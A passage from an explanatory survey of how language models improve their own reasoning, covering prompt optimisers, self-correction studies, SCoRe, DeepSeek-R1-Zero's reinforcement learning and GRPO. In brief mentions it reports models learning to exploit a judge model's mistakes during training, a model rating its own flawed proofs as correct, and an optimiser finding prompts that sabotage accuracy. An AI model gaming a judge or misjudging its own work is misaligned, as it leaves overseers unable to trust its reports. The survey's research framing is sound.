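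The results were weaker on artificial tasks with more steps. On the hardest arithmetic expressions tested, branching raised PaLM 2's accuracy from 0% to only 16%, partly because the model worked from left to right and ignored the order of operations. On puzzles about who is lying, it lost track of earlier conclusions. Wang and Zhou found that worked examples in a prompt play more of a "teaching" role on such tasks, for instance by showing the model how to write down the current state after each step. A prompt can therefore trigger reasoning the model can already do or teach it how to do the task, and an optimiser can find both kinds. "SOLUTION" seems to be a trigger, perhaps because worked answers follow that heading in textbooks. GEPA's page of search advice is closer to teaching, since it contains information about the task that the model took from its failures.

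### Where prompt rewriting stops helping

These methods have had little success in forecasting. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve*, a thesis at the University of Georgia, Kacholia had nine models analyse their past forecasts of world events and revise their own prompting strategies. The models, some of them trained for reasoning, did not improve their forecasts this way. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that evolving forecasting prompts with a genetic algorithm barely changed performance.

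Prompts written by people hardly help either, so these failures don't show that models are worse at writing them. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) first tested 38 prompts on four models, then added longer prompts and two reasoning models. Most prompts made a negligible difference. Mentioning base rates (how often similar events happen) helped slightly, while encouraging Bayesian reasoning did considerable harm. An automated optimiser built by Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting platform Metaculus, produced a statistically significant gain for the small model GPT-4.1-nano, a moderate gain for GPT-4.1, and none for DeepSeek-R1, which had been through reinforcement learning for reasoning. Such training may already do what a better prompt does, but three models are too few to establish this.

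Forecasts are also hard to learn from one at a time. If a model gives an event an 80% chance and the event doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been good. A model that looks for its mistake could then change a sound method.

In *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, a Carnegie Mellon University thesis, Hu (2026) found a similar problem in agents that use software tools. The agents met each task only once and had to carry lessons forward to the next, as they might in real use. Hu started with Agentic Context Engineering, a method in which an optimiser maintains a written playbook for the agent, and gave the optimiser a memory to test whether it could learn across episodes. Hu tried two versions, one of which first practised on tasks it could retry. Neither reliably beat the original method on AppWorld, a benchmark whose tasks resemble one another. With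 a smaller model, the optimiser with memory wrote a much longer playbook, and the agent did worse.

On Toolathlon, a harder and more varied benchmark, even the basic method brought no consistent improvement over agents that didn't adapt. Hu then audited 74 tasks that agents often failed. All 74 had problems in the benchmark, and only 35 also had good evidence of a mistake by the agent. In the other 39, an optimiser that blamed the agent would have drawn a lesson from a mistake the audit found no good evidence of. Hu chose the tasks because agents failed them, so the audit doesn't measure how faulty Toolathlon is overall.

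### Who controls the reasoning

None of the four main methods changes the model's parameters. The table shows who supplies the other inputs.

| Input | Promptbreeder | Self-Discover | GEPA | Chain-of-thought decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The model, starting from human text | The model, using a human list of thinking styles | The model, starting from short human prompts | None, apart from the question-and-answer format |
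| Problems | People, with answers | People, without answers | People, with answers or other scoring data | People, without answers |
| Example reasoning, besides training text | The model's own correct solutions, in some runs | A human-written plan for another task | None required | None |
| Scoring rule | An answer key | None | Human-built scoring and feedback | The model's confidence, by a formula people chose |
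| Control of search and stopping | A human-written genetic algorithm | A fixed three-step procedure, then the model's plan | A human-written search program | A program that tries ten openings |

Promptbreeder arguably passes the test of functional autonomy, because nobody could have fixed "SOLUTION" in advance, but the model only proposed that prompt, and the answer key selected it. The model often didn't have accurate information about which prompts were working. One type of mutation withheld the scores because the model had not used them sensibly. Another listed prompts from worst to best but told the model that the order was best to worst, which produced more varied prompts.

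GEPA leaves more decisions to the model, which reads the failures and works out what to change. People still determine what counts as an improvement, and the results depend heavily on that choice. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score, GEPA searched for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail without contradicting the task. It found one that added trivia about honey and the Nile, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied a placeholder from the instructions instead of giving its answer. The rule for choosing which prompt to revise also affects the results. On four benchmarks, GEPA gained 12.4 points when it revised a range of prompts that each did best on at least one problem, but only 6.1 when it always revised the prompt with the best overall score.

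Replacing a person's wording with a model's therefore does not by itself give the model control of its reasoning. Chain-of-thought decoding shows this most clearly. Nobody tells the model to reason, so the method meets the weakest sense of reasoning without human prompts, but an outside program still decides which replies to start and which one to keep. Self-Discover gives the model the most control, because the model chooses its own plan and no outside scoring process overrides that choice. However, it chooses from a list written by people and follows the same plan for every question of that type. In October 2026, the prompt optimiser tested in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) still began with a preset prompt, revised it using labelled mistakes, and selected the winner by its score on a validation set.

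## Models correcting their own answers without feedback

Without a score, a model has to find its own mistakes. Two methods from 2023 seemed to show that models could find and fix them. In Self-Refine, a model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it over several rounds. In Reflexion, an agent writes a note about what went wrong in a failed attempt and reads it before trying again. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can still improve their answers when nothing outside the model indicates which are right. They call this intrinsic self-correction.

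### The answer key in the loop

The prompt has three steps. The model answers a question, reviews its answer and writes feedback, then answers again using the feedback. One round takes three calls to the model, and two rounds take five.

Someone also has to decide when the model should stop revising. In earlier experiments, including Reflexion's, a program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the revisions when they matched. The model therefore could not change a right answer to a wrong one, and a request to try again implied that its last answer was wrong.

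With this stopping rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Replacing each rejected answer with a random guess would have done nearly as well. Each question has five options, so two different guesses from the remaining four would fix half the errors and bring accuracy to 87.9%.

When Huang and colleagues removed the answer key, the gains disappeared. These are results for 2023 models, which developers have long since replaced:

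| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | Up to two rounds, stopped by the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

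Huang and colleagues concluded that the models they tested could not reliably judge whether their own reasoning was correct. In one GSM8K problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5, and the question is what he spends in 30 days. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75, but when the next prompt told it to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake in the calculation. Because that prompt implies there is a problem, the researchers also tried more neutral versions on two other models. Llama 2's GSM8K score after one round of self-correction ranged from 43.5% to 58.0% depending on the wording, but no version raised either model's score above that of its first answers.

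They found a different flaw in one of Self-Refine's tests, which asks for a text that uses all of 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them, but the feedback prompt did. Stating the requirement clearly in the first prompt raised the share of concepts used from 53.0% to 81.8% before any revision. Revising then lowered it to 75.1%.

Revision should also be compared with other ways of using the same number of responses. Huang and colleagues tested a debate on GSM8K in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticised one another's answers. The debate improved on a single answer, which scored 76.7%, but by less than a majority vote over independent answers. With six responses, the debate scored 83.2% and the vote scored 85.3%. With nine, the debate scored 83.0% and the vote scored 88.2%.

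### How often a revision must succeed

A revision can fix wrong answers and spoil right ones. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, sets out how the two effects combine. Let *p* be the starting accuracy, *c* the share of wrong answers that the revision fixes, and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy changes by (1 − *p*)*c* − *ps*, so it rises only if

*c* > *s* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

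Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 problems right, and revising its answers makes 5% of the right ones wrong. That loses four right answers, so the revision has to fix more than four of the 20 wrong ones, or more than 20%, to raise accuracy. If the model starts with 95 right answers, the same error rate loses 4.75 on average, so the revision has to fix more than 95% of the five wrong ones. The next table shows the fix rate needed to keep accuracy unchanged.

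| Starting accuracy | If revision spoils 1% of right answers | If revision spoils 5% of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 5% |
| 80% | 4% | 20% |
| 95% | 19% | 95% |
| 98% | 49% | Impossible |

On 200 GSM8K problems, one round of revision reduced GPT-4's right answers from 191 to 183. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so Reitich calculates that the revision spoiled between 8 and 17 right ones. When revision stopped as soon as an answer matched the answer key, GPT-4 fixed four of the nine wrong answers and could not spoil any right ones.

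### Where a second look helps

The formula suggests that revision should work best where first answers are poor. Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024) found roughly this with GPT-3.5 in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*. They sampled four independent answers to each question, had the model criticise each one, and had it write a final answer using all the answers and critiques. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.2%. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, an automatic measure of similarity to reference answers rose from 66.8 to 72.8.

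To explain the difference, Li and colleagues looked at how many of the model's first answers were right and how difficult people considered the question. They added wrong answers to HotpotQA questions to cover a wider range of cases. Reflection stopped helping once about 20% of the candidate answers to easy questions were right, compared with 30% for medium questions and 50% for hard ones. This seems to be partly because critiques made the model less likely to choose the majority answer, which is harmful when the majority is right. This explanation is less certain for TruthfulQA, where they could not measure either factor as precisely. It is also hard to apply because users rarely know how many answers are right, so they suggest using agreement among the answers as a rough substitute.

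Newer models do better, particularly when an answer is easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on finding true-or-false values that satisfy every condition in a logical formula. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. On difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of all its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview gained about one percentage point.

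The 2023 finding therefore no longer holds for every task. But Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a majority vote, so their results don't resolve the objection about compute.

### SCoRe: training a model to revise

Training might teach models to change fewer right answers to wrong ones when they revise. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) started with Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose score on MATH competition problems fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised its answers.

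A model fine-tuned on its own successful corrections still fell from 55.4% to 41.2% accuracy when it revised its answers, because it had seen only cases where a change was needed. Another version, trained on wrong answers paired with right ones, gained 1.8 points from revision. Adding pairs in which both answers were right reduced that gain to zero, because the model became too reluctant to change its answers.

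Kumar and colleagues identify two reasons for these failures. First, the training examples contain the original model's mistakes, but the model makes different mistakes as it learns. In their tests, it got better at correcting the original model's mistakes and worse at correcting its own new ones. Second, a model can do equally well on the training problems by writing the best first answer it can and leaving it unchanged, so it needn't learn to revise.

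Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning so that the model practises on its current mistakes. It has two stages:

1. Training rewards the second answer, with a penalty that keeps the first answers close to the original model's. The model can then raise its reward mainly by revising better.
2. Training rewards both answers and adds a bonus of α(*r*₂ − *r*₁) to the second, where *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. Fixing an error earns 1 + α on the second attempt, while spoiling a right answer costs α.

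After this training, the model scored 60.0% on its first answers and 64.4% on its second, a gain of 4.4 points. Before training, revision had lowered its score by 11.2 points, and the reported improvement of 15.6 points is the difference between the two. Most of the improvement came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones, which happened on 15.8% of all problems before training and 1.4% after. The share of problems that revision fixed rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. On programming problems, where Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro, that share nearly doubled, from 7.9% to 15.2%, and revision added 12.2 points. On MATH, revision added only 2.2 points when the first stage of training was left out, and 2.6 when the bonus was left out.

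SCoRe also outperformed majority voting with the same number of solutions, which debate had failed to do. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent answers added 7.4 points, while generating 16 first answers and 16 revisions added 10.5.

The model revises its answers without an answer key, but training it required one. People also supplied the problems, told the model to look for an error, and decided that it would revise exactly once.

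### Revision within a reasoning trace

Models trained to reason often go back over their work without a second prompt, and reinforcement learning can strengthen this behaviour. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured its effect in eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. They used another model to mark each point in a reasoning trace where a possible answer appeared, then checked whether the text after it led to a different answer.

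More than 90% of the passages after a model's first answer confirmed the existing answer, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. This later text took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. These figures exclude mistakes a model caught before its first answer, so they probably understate how much it corrects overall.

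Reflection was more useful as training material than for correcting answers. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on reasoning traces cut off at either the first or the sixth possible answer, keeping the total amount of text equal. Models trained on the longer traces were 3.75 points more accurate on their first answers, but gained only 0.3 points more from later reflection.

Proofs need a different kind of check because they have no final number to compare. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that their proof-writing model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. They therefore based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on how accurately the model assessed it. The trained model's proofs improved as they allowed it more attempts, up to eight, with the process stopping early if the model gave itself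 full marks. Their own verifier graded these proofs and could have shared some of the model's mistakes. In a larger search, however, mathematicians judged that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Training for this self-assessment began with human judgments. Experts scored the first training proofs and the verifier's comments on them, using marking criteria that the developers wrote. An automated process replaced the expert labels only in the last two rounds of training.

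A program can also direct a model to check its own work without further training. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had a model solve a problem, list the errors in its solution and revise it, accepting a solution only if it passed five checks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the pipeline solved five of the six IMO problems. The same model scored 31.6% when it wrote 32 solutions and chose the best. The pipeline could repeat its cycle many times, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. It used no answer key or outside tools, but it depended on detailed marking instructions and a control program written by people. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a later system, Aletheia, that applies a similar cycle to research mathematics.

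### Reflection in a model's activations

Researchers have also looked for signs of reflection in a model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes text. They average the activations at points where the model is about to reflect and subtract the average at similar points where it isn't. The difference is a direction that they can add to the activations to encourage reflection or subtract to suppress it.

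Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, used this method to compare a small base model with a version trained to reason. The base model reflected in 0.6% of its answers to maths problems. When they gave it the trained model's working up to the point where that model wrote "wait", it reflected in 18.6%. This suggests that the base model had already gained some ability to reflect from pretraining. Strengthening the reflection direction raised accuracy by up to 12%, and weakening it shortened the output by more than 32% with little loss of accuracy.

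It is unclear how much of that gain came from reflection itself. *Reflection Steering* (2026) points out that a direction found this way also contains activity related to general reasoning, and removes the part that reflection and general reasoning share. In *ReflCtrl* (2025), activity along the direction rose and fell with the model's uncertainty, but suppressing it cut the computation needed to answer by up to 43.2% without reducing accuracy, so many of the reflections were unnecessary.

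Suppressing reflection seems easier than producing it. In *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, Chang, Lee and Wu (2025) gave small models a maths solution with a planted error, then a single cue. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 39.7% accuracy after cues such as "Wait", 29.5% after neutral symbols and 5.1% after cues such as "Answer". Changing the models' activations had similar effects, but encouraged reflection less than the cues did.

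Models may correct planted errors more easily than their own. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), models identified a false claim more often when it was presented as someone else's. Presenting it this way helped more than telling the models to distrust themselves. The experiments used only about 30 tasks per setting.

A model's activations can also contain information about an error that the model misses when asked to judge its answer. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B trivia questions and then had it judge its answers. It accepted 98% of the right answers but also 68% of the wrong ones. A second attempt still raised accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%.

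The model's activations at the line break after each answer, before any request to check it, predicted which wrong answers the model would flag with a score of 0.958, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best prediction from its outward behaviour, including its stated confidence, scored 0.715. The activations were much worse at predicting which changed answers would be right, scoring 0.614, and outward behaviour did no better than chance. A program that used the activations to decide when to revise would therefore still often choose badly.

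## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reinforcement learning on a model's own reasoning

SCoRe's developers trained a model to revise its answer once, when a prompt asked it to. In January 2025, DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to go back over its work without such a prompt, although its training rewarded only correct answers and the required format. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed training a model on its own successful reasoning.

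### STaR: keeping the reasoning that reaches the answer

STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, needs a pretrained model, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples. It repeats four steps:

1. The model answers every question, first writing out its reasoning in the style of the worked examples.
2. A program compares the answers with the answer key and discards any reasoning that led to a wrong one.
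3. For each question the model got wrong, the program adds the right answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model writes reasoning that leads to it. The program keeps this reasoning if it reaches the answer, and removes the hint.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on everything the program kept, and use the result in the next round.

Without the hints, the model would learn nothing from the questions it failed, and it would stop improving once it solved no new ones. In an example of how to use a hint, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out. The hint marks "grocery cart" as the correct answer, and the reasoning explains that the answer should be a place where groceries go before checkout.

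Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, it scored 36.6% with worked examples in its prompt and 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. With STaR, it scored 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on the answers. On GSM8K, STaR raised GPT-J's score from 3.1% to 10.7%, and the hints made little difference.

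The main weakness is that the program checks only the answer. A random guess on a five-option question is right a fifth of the time, so some bad reasoning gets into the training data. Zelikman and colleagues found solutions that merely asserted that the chosen answer had the property in the question. Sampling more varied attempts produced more right answers with wrong reasoning. Even so, in a small preliminary test, crowdworkers were 30% more likely to prefer STaR's reasoning to the untrained model's on questions that both got right.

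The model also has to solve some problems correctly at the start. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not start improving even on arithmetic. The method needs an answer key too, though Zelikman and colleagues suggested that a majority vote among the model's own answers might replace it, an approach later researchers tried.

"STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning" showed that its method approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In STaR, an attempt that scores 0 has no effect on the model, so it learns only from its successes.

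### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, and trained DeepSeek-R1 on written examples of reasoning as well. R1-Zero is therefore the better test of whether a model can develop its own way of reasoning. The developers gave it no worked solutions to imitate because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what it tried.

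DeepSeek's researchers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. A base model may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it, so they placed each problem inside a short template. The template describes a conversation in which an assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then gives the answer. It also specifies that the reasoning and the answer go inside separate pairs of tags.

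A program scored each response by fixed rules. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer matched the reference answer or, for programming problems, whether the code passed tests. The format reward encouraged the model to write its reasoning inside tags, separately from its answer. The program gave the two rewards equal weight, although the paper's introduction describes the reward as depending solely on correctness. DeepSeek did not use another model as the judge because it had found that models learn to exploit a judge's mistakes during long training runs.

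DeepSeek lists 26,000 maths problems, 17,000 competitive programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles among its reasoning data for reinforcement learning. It left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them.

### One update, worked through

DeepSeek used GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that GEPA's developers later chose for comparison. Its full name is Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model writes a group of responses to the same question, and the algorithm compares each response's reward with the group's average:

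*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for response *i*, std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and *A*ᵢ is the response's *advantage*, which determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that response.

Suppose the model writes eight responses and two are right. Without the format reward, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right response has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The algorithm then changes the parameters to make the right responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Unlike STaR, it learns from wrong responses as well as right ones.

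If all eight responses are right or all eight are wrong, their accuracy rewards all equal the average, so the model learns nothing from them. GRPO, like STaR, therefore requires a model that can already solve some of the problems some of the time.

The advantage applies to the whole response. If one of the two right responses contains a false start, the word "wait" and a correction, the update makes all three more likely. So checking can become more common without being rewarded directly, as long as responses that contain it are right more often. The same process can also reinforce habits that don't help but happen to appear in right answers.

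R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 responses per question. To keep the updates small, the algorithm limited how much any one response could change the model and penalized the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, which the developers replaced with the latest model every 400 steps.

### Accuracy, length and the "aha moment"

In the first version of DeepSeek's paper, from January 2025, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. The revised version gives a final score of 77.9%, as does a Nature Asia press release about the article *Nature* published in September 2025. Both versions report 86.7% for a majority vote over several answers. The other details of DeepSeek's training and results here come from the revised version.

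The gains were largest on hard problems. On MATH, accuracy on the three easiest of the five difficulty levels soon reached 90% to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%.

The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. At step 8,200, Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum length of a response from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and they say that accuracy and length both jumped as a result. Although the model learned to use the extra space, people decided when it became available, which complicates the paper's description of the growth as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation".

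The best-known example of the model's new behaviour comes from an intermediate version that was asked to find the sum of the real solutions of √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*. The model squared both sides twice, reached an equation containing *x*⁴, and then wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started again from the original equation. The published extract stops before the answer, so it doesn't show whether starting again helped.

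To measure such behaviour over the whole run, three experts chose a list of words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake", "but" and "check". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. The developers raised the length limit at about that point, which may have contributed.

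The count of reflective words is weak evidence that the model reflected more intensively, because a longer response contains more words of every kind. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that correct responses to 500 MATH problems averaged 621 characters for the base model and 4,965 for R1-Zero, an eightfold increase. If DeepSeek counted words per response, the reflective words may have increased no faster than the rest of the text.

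### Did the reasoning emerge by itself?

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reported DeepSeek's claim that the model learned strategies such as checking its work without following tactics that people prescribed. The claim is true in the sense that nobody rewarded checking or supplied solutions to copy during reinforcement learning. But people chose the problems and the answer key, and the prompt template required reasoning before the answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the models' reasoning, describes the template as a way to guide R1-Zero's reasoning into a specific format.

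Liu and colleagues changed the template to find out how much it contributed. They used base models from Qwen, a family developed by the Chinese company Alibaba that many researchers had used to reproduce DeepSeek's result. The table gives average scores on five sets of maths problems before any reinforcement learning.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
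| The question in R1-Zero's template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| The question in Qwen's own template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| The question after four worked examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| The question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |

These models did best with no template. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models' pretraining text included questions joined to answers, so that the models already behaved like fine-tuned ones. The team then trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning with each template and with none. With suitable training problems, it reached about 40% in every case.

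The model therefore didn't need an instruction to think first. But the experiment also shows that a template can exaggerate the gains from reinforcement learning. The smaller model gained more than 30 points over its starting score with R1-Zero's template, but about 7 over its starting score with the question alone. Most of the larger gain came from recovering an ability that the template had suppressed.

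This second finding does not directly apply to R1-Zero. Of the base models tested, DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely to answer a question without a template, and R1-Zero's template made it more likely to answer. The template probably helped this model by getting it to attempt problems instead of just continuing the text.

Reflection was also present before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on the 500 MATH problems and found a fair number of responses in which it reconsidered its work. One contained "Aha!", and another "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." They counted a response only if both a keyword search and a second model identified reflection, since either method alone made mistakes. For example, a model that tries successive values of *k* may write "check again" as part of its method, without reconsidering anything it has written.

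Training made R1-Zero reflect more often than its base model, but it is less clear how much the reflection helped. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses from R1-Zero to each question in a set and compared the responses that contained reflection with those that didn't. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. They note that reflection could still have helped during training by leading the model to try more approaches.

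The phrase "aha moment" is a poor indicator of whether a model has learned to correct itself. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites a reproduction of DeepSeek's training in which the model learned elaborate self-correction but never expressed it in such human-sounding words.

R1-Zero's first reflections may have come from its pretraining data. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek write that the base model learned from web pages and e-books containing a great deal of maths and code, and therefore a significant amount of written reasoning. They report that some of the pages also contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek had not set out to include. R1-Zero had therefore already learned from reasoning by both people and other models before reinforcement learning began.

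The evidence supports the claim that reinforcement learning made the base model's existing ways of working through problems more frequent, longer and more successful, without a person marking which ones to keep. It does not show that the model learned to reason from nothing. How far the training also added abilities that the base model lacked is disputed.

### Four behaviours that made training work

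If reinforcement learning builds on what a model already does, models that start with different behaviors should improve by different amounts. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* with two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. They trained both on Countdown, a game where the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

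They looked for four behaviours in the models' reasoning, which this puzzle can illustrate:

- *Verification* means checking a result, for instance by working out that 30 − 25 + 3 is 8 and that 8 × 4 is 32.
- *Backtracking* means giving up an approach that fails, as when 30 + 4 − 3 comes to 31 and the model starts again.
- *Subgoal setting* means choosing an intermediate target, such as making 8 first.
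- *Backward chaining* means working from the goal, by noticing that 32 is 8 × 4 and asking how to get 8 from the other numbers.

Both models started with similarly low scores and trained for the same 250 steps. Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama from the start. Its score began to climb around step 30, as its responses became longer and it verified and backtracked more. Llama did little verifying or backtracking throughout training.

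This difference alone doesn't show that the behaviours caused the improvement, since the two models differ in many other ways. Gandhi and colleagues therefore briefly fine-tuned Llama, before reinforcement learning, on Countdown solutions that displayed the behaviours, a step they call priming. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the solutions. In some versions, they removed the reasoning or replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length.

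| Model before reinforcement learning | Countdown result afterwards |
|---|---|
| Qwen, unchanged | About 60% |
| Llama, unchanged | About 30% |
| Llama, primed with empty reasoning or filler | About 30% to 35% |
| Llama, primed with all four behaviours | Similar to Qwen or better |
| Llama, primed with all four behaviours in wrong solutions only | The same as with correct solutions |

The filler result rules out the explanation that Llama only needed more tokens, much as Wei and colleagues' row of dots ruled it out for prompting. The result with wrong solutions is more surprising. Llama could not have learned the right answers from those examples, so it must have learned a way of working through problems. Reinforcement learning, which did use the right answers, could then select the attempts where that approach succeeded.

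When Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama with all four behaviours, training made backtracking and verification more common, but subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. Each of the declining behaviours survived when they paired it with backtracking alone. Nobody chose this outcome in advance, so which methods survived did depend on what the model learned. The behaviours also changed form. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found a solution, so a count of verification phrases would miss some of this checking.

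Because Claude's solutions were an artificial source of these habits and came from the same game that the model went on to play, Gandhi and colleagues also tried changing Llama's pretraining. They found that backtracking and verification were infrequent even in collections of mathematical web pages. They used another model to select pages that contained the four behaviours and rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. After further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this text, Llama improved about as much as Qwen. The same amount of mathematical text with few of the behaviours helped little.

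These experiments give the best evidence that the behaviours cause improvement. They also show that people can supply these behaviours indirectly, by choosing the training text. However, the main comparison covers only two small models, and the experiments use a single game that rewards trial and error. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that other tasks may depend on different behaviours. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) includes the four categories in a scheme for classifying the steps in a model's reasoning.

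Liu and colleagues found a similar dependence on pretraining in maths. Reinforcement learning raised Llama-3.2-3B's average score only from 3.3% to 6.8%. After the model was further pretrained on mathematical text, including questions joined to answers, the same procedure raised its score from 0.1% to 20.7%. A model's initial accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how much it will gain from reinforcement learning.

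### How a model learns when to stop

A trained model stops by producing an end marker, and reinforcement learning changes the probability of that marker as it does for any other token. If longer attempts at hard problems are right more often, the model becomes more likely to keep writing on such problems.

DeepSeek-R1 uses fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones, although it still reasons too long about some easy questions. It learned this partly through reinforcement learning, but its developers also gave it some direct lessons in when to be brief, which R1-Zero did not have. While preparing its first training examples, they used short worked examples of sums such as 5 + 4 to obtain suitably brief solutions to simple problems. They also included simple queries such as "hello" with no reasoning.

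Even without such lessons, a longer response doesn't always mean that the model has learned to think for longer. Liu and colleagues showed that the usual form of GRPO can increase length by accident, because it divides each response's contribution by the number of tokens in it. In the earlier example, each wrong response had an advantage of −0.58. The penalty per token is 0.00058 if the response is 1,000 tokens long, but only 0.000058 if it is 10,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less strongly than short ones. Among right answers, it favours shorter ones.

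Liu and colleagues removed this division. They also removed the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. They call the corrected algorithm Dr. GRPO. In tests on a small Qwen model, responses still grew longer as the reward rose, so some of the growth reflected learning. Ordinary GRPO kept lengthening responses after the improvement had slowed, but Dr. GRPO did not. With Dr. GRPO, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy did not fall.

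It is uncertain how much this bias affected R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues attribute part of R1-Zero's growth to the division by length, but the formula in DeepSeek's paper does not include that division. R1-Zero's wrong answers to MATH problems averaged 8,206 characters, compared with 4,965 for its right ones. But harder problems produce both longer attempts and more mistakes, which could explain the difference without any bias.

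By 2026, developers were also training models to reason more efficiently. *Apriel-Reasoner*, for example, concerns reinforcement learning for efficient, general-purpose reasoning. Many commercial models also have an effort setting that lets users request more or less reasoning. The model still determines where to stop on a given problem, but people influence this through the reward, the length limit and the effort setting.

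### What people still supplied

R1-Zero removed the worked examples that STaR had needed, but left several other human inputs in place.

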